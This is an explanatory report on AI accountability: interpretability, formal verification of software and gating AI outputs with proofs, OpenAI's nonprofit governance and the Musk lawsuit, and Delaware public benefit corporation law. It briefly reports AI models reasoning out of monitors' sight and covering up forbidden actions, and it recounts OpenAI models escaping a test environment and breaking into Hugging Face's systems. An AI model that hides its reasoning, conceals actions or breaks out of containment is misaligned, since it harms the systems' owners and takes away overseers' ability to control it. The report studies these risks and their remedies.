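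The change is partly a response to new problems. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey also mentions cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, which interpretability methods are meant to reveal.

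Anthropic's new priorities are still consistent with Amodei's goal, and arguably closer to it than the old ones were, because detecting problems doesn't require a full explanation of the model. But a tool that reliably detected most problems would presumably be good enough to serve as a main line of defence, and the team says its tools are not. So Anthropic had not reached the goal by early December 2026. Amodei did not specify whether "by 2027" meant the start or the end of that year, so the company may have a year left.

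The new priorities are a bigger problem for the goal of "interpretable" AGI, at least if "interpretable" means that people can explain how a model works. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025). Two of the best-resourced teams in the field have therefore stopped treating a complete explanation as their main aim.

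Researchers at Goodfire, which sells interpretability, are more optimistic. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field was mistaken about superposition and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He revisited InceptionV1, the image model that had led many people to believe networks were hopelessly tangled. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable.

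Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. "Easily interpretable" is also partly the observer's judgement. Goodfire has a better measure in related work, where it generated explanations of neurons automatically and found that they predicted when the neurons would fire. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises this work but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading labs' unpublished architectures. The post also returns to the research's original purpose, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Someone could label every neuron in a model correctly and still be surprised by what the neurons do together in a new situation.

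Claude counts as interpretable if researchers only need to find some planted flaws and read some internal states. No large language model, including Claude, meets the stricter standard that people can explain and predict what the model does in general.

### Verifiable: how a proof works

A proof could in principle avoid the sampling problem, because it covers every case and not just the ones somebody tried. For a hospital pump that delivers a drug in pulses, an engineer would begin with a specification, a precise rule that the pump must obey, such as never delivering more than 10 ml in any hour. The rule is about fluid, but the pump's software only sends electrical signals, so the engineer also needs a model of the world that connects the two. Part of that model might be a measured range for each pulse, such as 0.9 to 1.1 ml.

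The engineer then proves from the code that the software never sends more than nine pulses in any hour, whatever buttons anyone presses. Nine pulses deliver at most 9.9 ml, so the rule holds. Finally, a program called a proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the ones before it.

The checker makes it reasonable to let an AI write proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it closely even when the proof is far too long for anyone to read.

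The checker cannot test whether the model of the world is true. If the hospital fits a wider tube and each pulse now delivers 1.2 ml, nine pulses deliver 10.8 ml, and the patient gets an overdose even though the proof is still valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees for AI systems that use the same three components: a specification, a world model and a verifier that produces a proof or some other quantitative bound. They grade possible versions of each from weak to strong.

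| Component | A weak version | A stronger version | The strongest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the rule holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
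| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a verifier strong enough only if it at least establishes how much of the system's possible behaviour it has left unchecked. Most current safety testing does not establish this.

A guarantee can also allow for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI takes n steps, a property proved within the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. So even a very accurate model gives a weak guarantee for an AI agent that works on its own for a long time.

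### The proofs about 123 software libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software took too much work for most uses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse).

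The libraries all belonged to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Each fuzz test already includes a simple definition of correct behaviour. According to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

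The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is good evidence that the specifications were substantive, because a trivial one would not have exposed bugs.

The guarantee is nevertheless narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it covers 239 points at which tests enter the libraries, inputs under 64 MB, and a modelled version of a RISC-V chip running Linux. The proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but generally not that it gives the right answer. A library for reading dates could get every date wrong and still satisfy such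 a theorem. For one Linux kernel component, which handles compressed data, Claude proved the stronger result that the code follows its published technical standard.

RISC-V is also a much less common type of chip than x86, which runs most servers and many personal computers. A week later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof about a complete x86 program. Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program from start to finish (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Like the Anthropic project, it concerns the machine code that runs, so people have to trust the hardware but not the compiler. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

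### Why a proof about an AI's code is not a proof about the AI

These theorems are about the libraries, not Claude, and the proofs Claude wrote would be just as valid if a person had written them. They also don't limit what Claude does next, so after proving a library free of memory errors, it could still write insecure code or give somebody dangerous advice.

A theorem about Claude would have to concern its weights. For example, one might try to prove that every prompt up to some length produces an output with a certain property. The proof would need to track how billions of weights transform the prompt. No programmer arranged these weights for a purpose, so they have little of the structure that makes proofs about ordinary code manageable. Researchers have proved limited properties of small neural networks, but not the broad safety of a large language model.

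A company can get a guarantee without proving anything about the model. It puts a gate between the AI and the outside world, and the gate releases code only if it comes with a valid proof that the code meets a specification. All the released code then meets the specification, even if the AI is incompetent or hostile. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that their approach works for an AI that remains uninterpretable. A system can therefore be verifiable without being interpretable. But the gate has to be the AI's only way to affect the world, and it protects people only against the failures that the specification rules out.

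Another option is to take the AI out of the finished product. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists, among other approaches to "guaranteed safety by design", research on turning what a model has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. It illustrates the limits with a physicist who could write a program for the method they discovered for steering a rocket, but not for the way they recognize their own mother. Much of what makes language models useful is probably similarly hard to write as a program.

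### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees from software to AI systems that act in the world. They propose that AI should do most of the work of finding proofs and building world models, for instance by writing simulations that experts can read and audit. Their examples range from translating code between languages, which is nearly ordinary verification, to self-driving cars, household robots and medical diagnosis. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) develops part of this agenda by proposing agents that learn to predict their environment while also building a simplified symbolic version of it that a program can prove things about.

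*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that cites 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe. For example, a model could predict traffic correctly 99.9% of the time but make most of its errors about children running into the road. Errors can also enter through what the system observes and remembers, how it evaluates its plans, and how it updates itself.

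Specifying what to prove is a deeper problem. Suppose a developer wanted to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and their circumstances, so the proof would need a very detailed model of the world. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would mean reading beliefs out of the network reliably, which interpretability researchers can't yet do. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge all of these difficulties.

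Developers can replace harm with something easier to define, such as a list of forbidden phrases. They could then prove fairly easily that the chatbot never outputs those phrases, but it could still explain how to make a poison using other words. A capable system pursuing a goal is also likely to find the gap between the written rule and what the developers meant.

This problem becomes more prominent as proofs become easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 translated some of the company's own software into formal language and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result, but argue that such a run finds bugs without establishing that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They say the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs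 to choosing what to prove. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the library proofs support their claim, because the researchers in that case could take their specifications from existing tests. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but gets little confidence from hearing that somebody has formally verified a system, partly because people mean such different things by the phrase.

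Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world and on some idea of what the AI should do, and that a formal approach at least makes these explicit so others can criticize them. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible.

The first reply is largely right, but it understates an advantage of testing. A human grader can often recognize a harmful answer without being able to define harm, whereas a proof requires a definition first. The second reply is weaker, because an AI's weights could encode an excellent understanding of the world in a form that no expert could audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off of this sort for human behaviour, and suggest proving that the AI is safe for a range of things people might do. But the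 wider that range, the less the AI can do. A chemistry tutor that has to be safe for every possible student, including one who wants to make explosives, may not be able to teach much chemistry.

Some narrower proposals avoid these difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Such a synthesizer needs only a list of forbidden sequences, not a definition of harm, although someone would have to update the list as AI gets better at designing new dangerous sequences.

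## Charity law and OpenAI's nonprofit purpose

Tests and proofs can establish facts about a model, but they can't show whose interests its developer serves. OpenAI is unusual among AI developers because its mission is also a legal duty. A nonprofit corporation, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business that sells ChatGPT. A nonprofit must use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding document.

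### How a charitable purpose binds

The founders of a nonprofit corporation write its purpose into its certificate of incorporation, and everything the charity owns must serve that purpose. The charity may pay salaries and own a business, but it can't hand its profits to the people who run it. If it transfers an asset to private investors, it must get fair value in return. Its directors owe duties of loyalty and care, as company directors do, but to the charity and its purpose instead of to shareholders.

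The mission line on OpenAI's tax forms doesn't set this purpose, so OpenAI could drop "safely" from that line without changing its legal duties. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, still treats safety as part of the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

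A broad purpose constrains directors less than a narrow one. Directors of a charity that exists to run a hospital in a particular town clearly breach their duty if they close the hospital and buy a golf course. It is much harder to say which decisions fail to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's directors could sincerely argue that taking billions from investors serves the purpose, because a developer that can't afford computing power will have little influence over how AGI turns out.

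The law protects a charity's money more firmly. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became for-profit in the 1990s, the state made it give up its charitable value, and roughly $3 billion went to two new health foundations. LAist reported that critics cited this precedent when they asked for OpenAI's assets to go to an independent nonprofit.

### Why donors and the public usually can't sue

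A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. California's attorney general has "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, according to the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. That responsibility covers nonprofits from other states that do business in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

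Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Donors usually lack it because they no longer own the money they gave, so the law doesn't treat them as losing anything if the charity misuses it. Members of the public usually lack it because their individual stake is too small and general. Courts also worry that charities would have to spend their funds defending lawsuits from anyone who disliked a decision.

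However, a charity's own directors can often sue, and so can some donors who attached conditions to a gift. A donor who gives a museum $10 million on the written condition that it buy Dutch paintings may have a case if it builds a car park instead, but a donor who set no conditions probably doesn't.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit depended partly on which of these donors he resembled. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million over several years, and left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California.

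Musk claimed that the defendants had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and profited from doing so (unjust enrichment). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing in OpenAI. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit business dismantled.

The trial lasted three weeks. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He also questioned Brockman about a journal from OpenAI's early years, where Brockman had written that creating a for-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt".

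OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, had tried to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and sued only after starting a rival, xAI. One of them also argued that Musk gave his money without conditions and so "does not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The outcome of the case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if he knew about the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that he stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the limits on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez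 Rogers twice declined to end the case on this ground before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and they did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was the judge's, but she immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She had already begun hearing evidence on remedies, from an expert who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

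The court did not decide whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, or whether anyone had enriched themselves unjustly. Both sides still described the result as if it had settled more. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!", as The Decoder (2026) reported. The jury's finding implies that Musk knew of the conduct he complained about by 2021, but not that the conduct was right or wrong.

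Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the case set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). There appears to have been no decision on an appeal by early December 2026, but such appeals often take more than a year. His chances look poor. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the deadline was a question of fact and that substantial evidence supported the finding (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if he won, the likely result would be another trial.

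The verdict shouldn't stop an attorney general from suing over the same conduct, since neither state was a party. But both attorneys general had made a deal with OpenAI before the trial.

### How OpenAI restructured

From 2019 to 2025 the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm outright. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education, and would have no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

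OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 under pressure from Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed the plan in discussions with the two states. The version OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 created the public benefit corporation but left the nonprofit with the power to choose the corporation's directors.

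In place of the profits above the cap, the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth $130 billion. The fairness of this exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the caps, but would receive only $780 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the caps, but would receive $130 billion from its stake. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it does extremely well, which is the case the caps were meant for.

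The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't value the whole exchange. The coalition also worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when it should be cautious.

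Two members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, complain that no independent appraiser confirmed the price (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*). This is hard to reconcile with Delaware's account, since Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction and made fair treatment of the nonprofit one of her three aims. But the analysis was done privately for a regulator, so the public can't use it to check the price.

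The critics may also overestimate what OpenAI gave up. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that formal control by outsiders is often weak because a start-up depends on whoever supplies its money and computing power. Even directors who care only about the public may give in to these suppliers if the company would otherwise fail. On this view, profit caps do little to restrain a technology company that invests mainly to get early access to a product.

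### What the attorneys general obtained

California's terms are in a six-page agreement signed on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's largely matching terms are in a Statement of No Objection issued the next day. In return for these terms, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

The foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only with a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that can vote for directors. Because control comes from the Class N shares, the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. It could also give up the Class N shares if its own directors decided to.

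The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". They may weigh profit on everything else. The agreement counts every decision of the Safety and Security Committee as a safety issue but doesn't otherwise define the term, so it's unclear, for example, whether the rule covers lobbying against a safety law.

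The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in both the development and the release of models. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. The agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions, under a separate contract. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is public.

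Within a year, the foundation had to have at least one director besides Kolter who does not also serve on the company's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they don't work for OpenAI and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that standard.

The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

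The notice requirement doesn't give Bonta a veto, but if he disliked a proposed change, he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The agreement makes going to court easier because OpenAI accepts that a San Francisco court will decide disputes. OpenAI also can't end the agreement without California's written consent, which makes it much harder to change than a mission statement on a website. The agreement sets no fines, so the consequences of a breach would depend on what a court ordered.

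California also had its own interests in the deal. The agreement's first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and its preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. These interests gave Bonta a reason to avoid a fight that might drive OpenAI elsewhere, though they don't show that he was lenient.

### Which terms anyone can check

Outsiders can most easily check the terms about who sits on which board, but the terms that matter most for safety are harder to check because they depend on private documents or on directors' reasons for their decisions.

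| Term | Who can check it | First-year record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation appoints the company's directors | Anyone, from company filings | Foundation still held its Class N shares in September 2026 |
| Second foundation-only director | Anyone | Met on 9 September 2026 |
| Annual report on the mission | Anyone can see if it exists, but whether it shows progress is a judgment | None by early September 2026 |
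| Meetings with California's attorney general | OpenAI and the attorney general | Not public |
| Committee's approval right | OpenAI and the attorney general, who receives the contract | Two formal delays of models, at unknown dates |
| Majority of independent directors | Names are public, but the company's board judges independence | Disputed |
| Only the mission counts on safety | Hard for anyone, since it depends on directors' reasons | Disputed |

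In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, assessed 20 commitments in the agreements. It found OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed" compliant on eight, usually because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition identified no definite breach, but for many of the terms it had almost no evidence either way.

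### The committee's first year

When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Some evidence emerged at Musk's trial in May 2026, when Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back.

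This is the best public evidence that the committee has real power. But it comes from the committee's own chair, who didn't say which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. The committee has existed since 2024, so the delays may predate the agreements. If the company never resists, that may be because it respects the committee, or because the committee has only asked for things that were easy to grant.

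A harder test of the nonprofit purpose came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible. In late June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

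Not For Private Gain argues that this casts doubt on whether OpenAI puts its mission first on safety. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke this rule. The rule limits what directors may consider, and the engineers who let the tests continue were not directors. If no director knew about the problem, none weighed profit against safety. That would be a failure of oversight, and it would show that the rule covers little, since staff make most of a company's safety decisions.

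It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, and in August the company paused part of its work on its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security rules. The committee's members are part-time, and in September 2026 there was no public sign that they had their own staff. Although the foundation is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety, Taylor testified at the trial that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

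### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to the foundation's board only. This met the requirement for a second separate director about seven weeks before the deadline. In 2025 Not For Private Gain had called for someone independent with expertise in what the foundation now oversees, and Christiano fits that description well.

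His appointment doesn't change who has the majority. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of those voting on whether to remove the company's directors would be voting on their own seats. The agreement deals with this conflict mainly through annual training on which duties apply in each role. Christiano and Kolter, the other two directors, can ask awkward questions and put objections on record, but they need at least four more votes to win.

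Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Altman is the only director on OpenAI's staff, so the requirement that most directors be independent is met if independence only means not working for OpenAI. It is doubtful whether running one of OpenAI's customers or suppliers compromises a director's independence.

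### The OpenAI Report Card

A year after the deal, critics graded OpenAI's performance in the *OpenAI Report Card*. EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly wrote it. The critics quote from a letter they say they wrote to Bonta in May 2026, and the quoted words closely match EyesOnOpenAI's announcement of its own letter to him that month (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026).

The Report Card says OpenAI met the minimum requirements for board control "but not the intent". This seems fair, although its complaint that Christiano arrived "at the last minute" is not. It also describes a "pattern of self-dealing". Its main example is OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, made about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract (Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate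 execs' ties*). A personal stake makes a contract suspicious, but the deal could still be proper if directors without a stake approved it on fair terms.

The Report Card is less reliable on safety. Its headline verdict is that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission", but the wording changed on a tax form, and the agreement preserves the mission in the certificate of incorporation. The Report Card also says the agreement requires the foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The agreement actually requires the company to supply whatever staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and lets the foundation's board decide if the two disagree. If the committee is short of staff, the directors may not have asked for more.

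OpenAI told Bonta in a letter before the deal that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025). Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Jennings said both attorneys general would hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety".

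The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants Bonta to reopen the deal, arguing that evidence from Musk's trial suggests OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta. The agreement allows this because his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. According to Aguilar and Bracy, his office had confirmed to the coalition by July 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI.

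Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* reported in November 2026 that California Attorney General Bonta had sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company, but its title page cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not charity law. This may be because it is much easier to prove that a company misled or endangered people than that it failed to benefit humanity.

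## Public benefit corporations and the duty to balance

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, so its mission gets most of its legal force from its status as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI's business is now a Delaware PBC too. Delaware law lets a PBC's directors decide almost entirely for themselves how to balance profit against other interests, and only stockholders can challenge the balance they choose.

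### The three interests

Delaware's PBC law took effect in August 2013 and takes up eight sections of the state's corporate code. Section 362, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The benefit can be artistic, medical, technological or of almost any other kind, so a company that makes comfortable shoes could probably qualify.

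Some early PBCs didn't name a specific benefit. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) describes charters that promised only to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Such charters defeated the purpose of requiring a specific benefit, which was to give directors a definite mission and let stockholders know what it was.

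Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", and the stated benefit, but it doesn't rank them. Suppose a new model would earn $3 billion a year and speed up medical research, but would also put many translators out of work. The directors have to consider all of this, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give translators' jobs relative to revenue, so a board that gave profit nearly all the weight could still say that it had balanced these interests.

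The group of people "materially affected" is unusually large for an AI developer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the warning is right, Anthropic's conduct could materially affect everyone alive. People's interests in AI conflict, so a duty to consider all of them rarely determines a single decision.

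### Anthropic's stated benefit

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives its specific public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", carried out "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording, which appears on the filing's cover, includes no test, threshold or date, and the cover doesn't define "responsible".

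If a rival were about to release a more powerful model, the clause would allow Anthropic's directors either to hold their own model back for three months of extra testing or to release it immediately. They could defend the delay as responsible, or defend the release as a long-term benefit on the theory that a careful developer has to stay at the frontier to influence how the technology develops.

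The second argument resembles one made by Anthropic's founders, who believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). If they are right, most of what makes the company money also serves its public benefit, and the directors will seldom see a conflict to balance. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026).

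The clause also treats building advanced AI as part of the benefit. A stockholder who thought Anthropic should build it more slowly could appeal to the word "responsible", but one who thought it should stop altogether would find little support in the text. The word also excludes some conduct, such as knowingly selling a bioweapons assistant because the buyer paid well, though other laws would probably cover a case that extreme. The clause is least clear about the less clear-cut decisions that a developer faces with each release.

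### How much courts defer to the board

Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duty in a balancing decision if they have informed themselves, they have no disqualifying personal interest, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report that estimates a 2% chance that a model will cause a serious cyberattack. They question the safety staff for an afternoon and vote to release it. A judge who would have voted against release would still have to uphold the decision, because some sensible people would accept that risk. A plaintiff would have a better chance of winning by showing that the directors never opened the report. In practice, the law therefore regulates the directors' decision-making process much more than the decision itself.

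Owning stock doesn't disqualify a director unless it would also create a conflict at an ordinary company. So a director with $100 million of Anthropic shares can usually vote on a release that would raise their price.

Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from damages except for serious misconduct such as disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies do so. If a director had no conflict of interest, section 365(c) treats a failure to balance as neither, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A stockholder who won would more likely get an order blocking or reversing the decision than money, and the order might come too late if the company had already released the model.

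The ordinary PBC duty also lets directors weigh profit when they decide questions of safety, which OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general forbid.

### What PBCs report

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use anyone else's standard, although its certificate or bylaws can require both.

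A board that chooses its own standards can legally choose easy ones. Anthropic could measure responsibility by the number of safety papers it published, which would probably look good every year. It could also use a harder measure, such as the share of models it released before finishing every planned safety test.

Companies have often ignored even stricter reporting rules. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) examined how many benefit corporations in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia had produced the yearly report that those states require companies to make available to the public. He started with 123 companies formed by the end of 2012, of which 100 were still active in July 2014. Only eight had a report, whereas he had expected 30 to 60% to have one.

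Murray searched the websites of 76 companies and wrote to the other 24, which had no website. He contacted them all within a week so that word wouldn't spread and prompt companies to write a report quickly. Two replied, and both said they had no report. Leaving out the 22 that never replied raises the share of companies with a report only to about 10%.

These were mostly young companies, and some may not have known the rule. One told Murray that it had no report because it had no revenue yet, but the law doesn't exempt companies without revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI have plenty of lawyers, so the study is a poor guide to whether they will report. It is better evidence that nobody was enforcing the requirement. Delaware sets no express penalty for a missing report, according to the textbook chapter *Benefit Corporations*, while a few states, including Florida and New Jersey, have added penalties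 or other means of enforcement.

Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide, explains that larger PBCs often include their benefit reports in a public sustainability report. Many of these reports use general standards for environmental and social reporting. These can help readers compare companies' carbon emissions, but they were designed for businesses in general and are unlikely to reveal whether a company released an AI model too early. Now that Anthropic has public stockholders, any statement it sends them will probably become public too.

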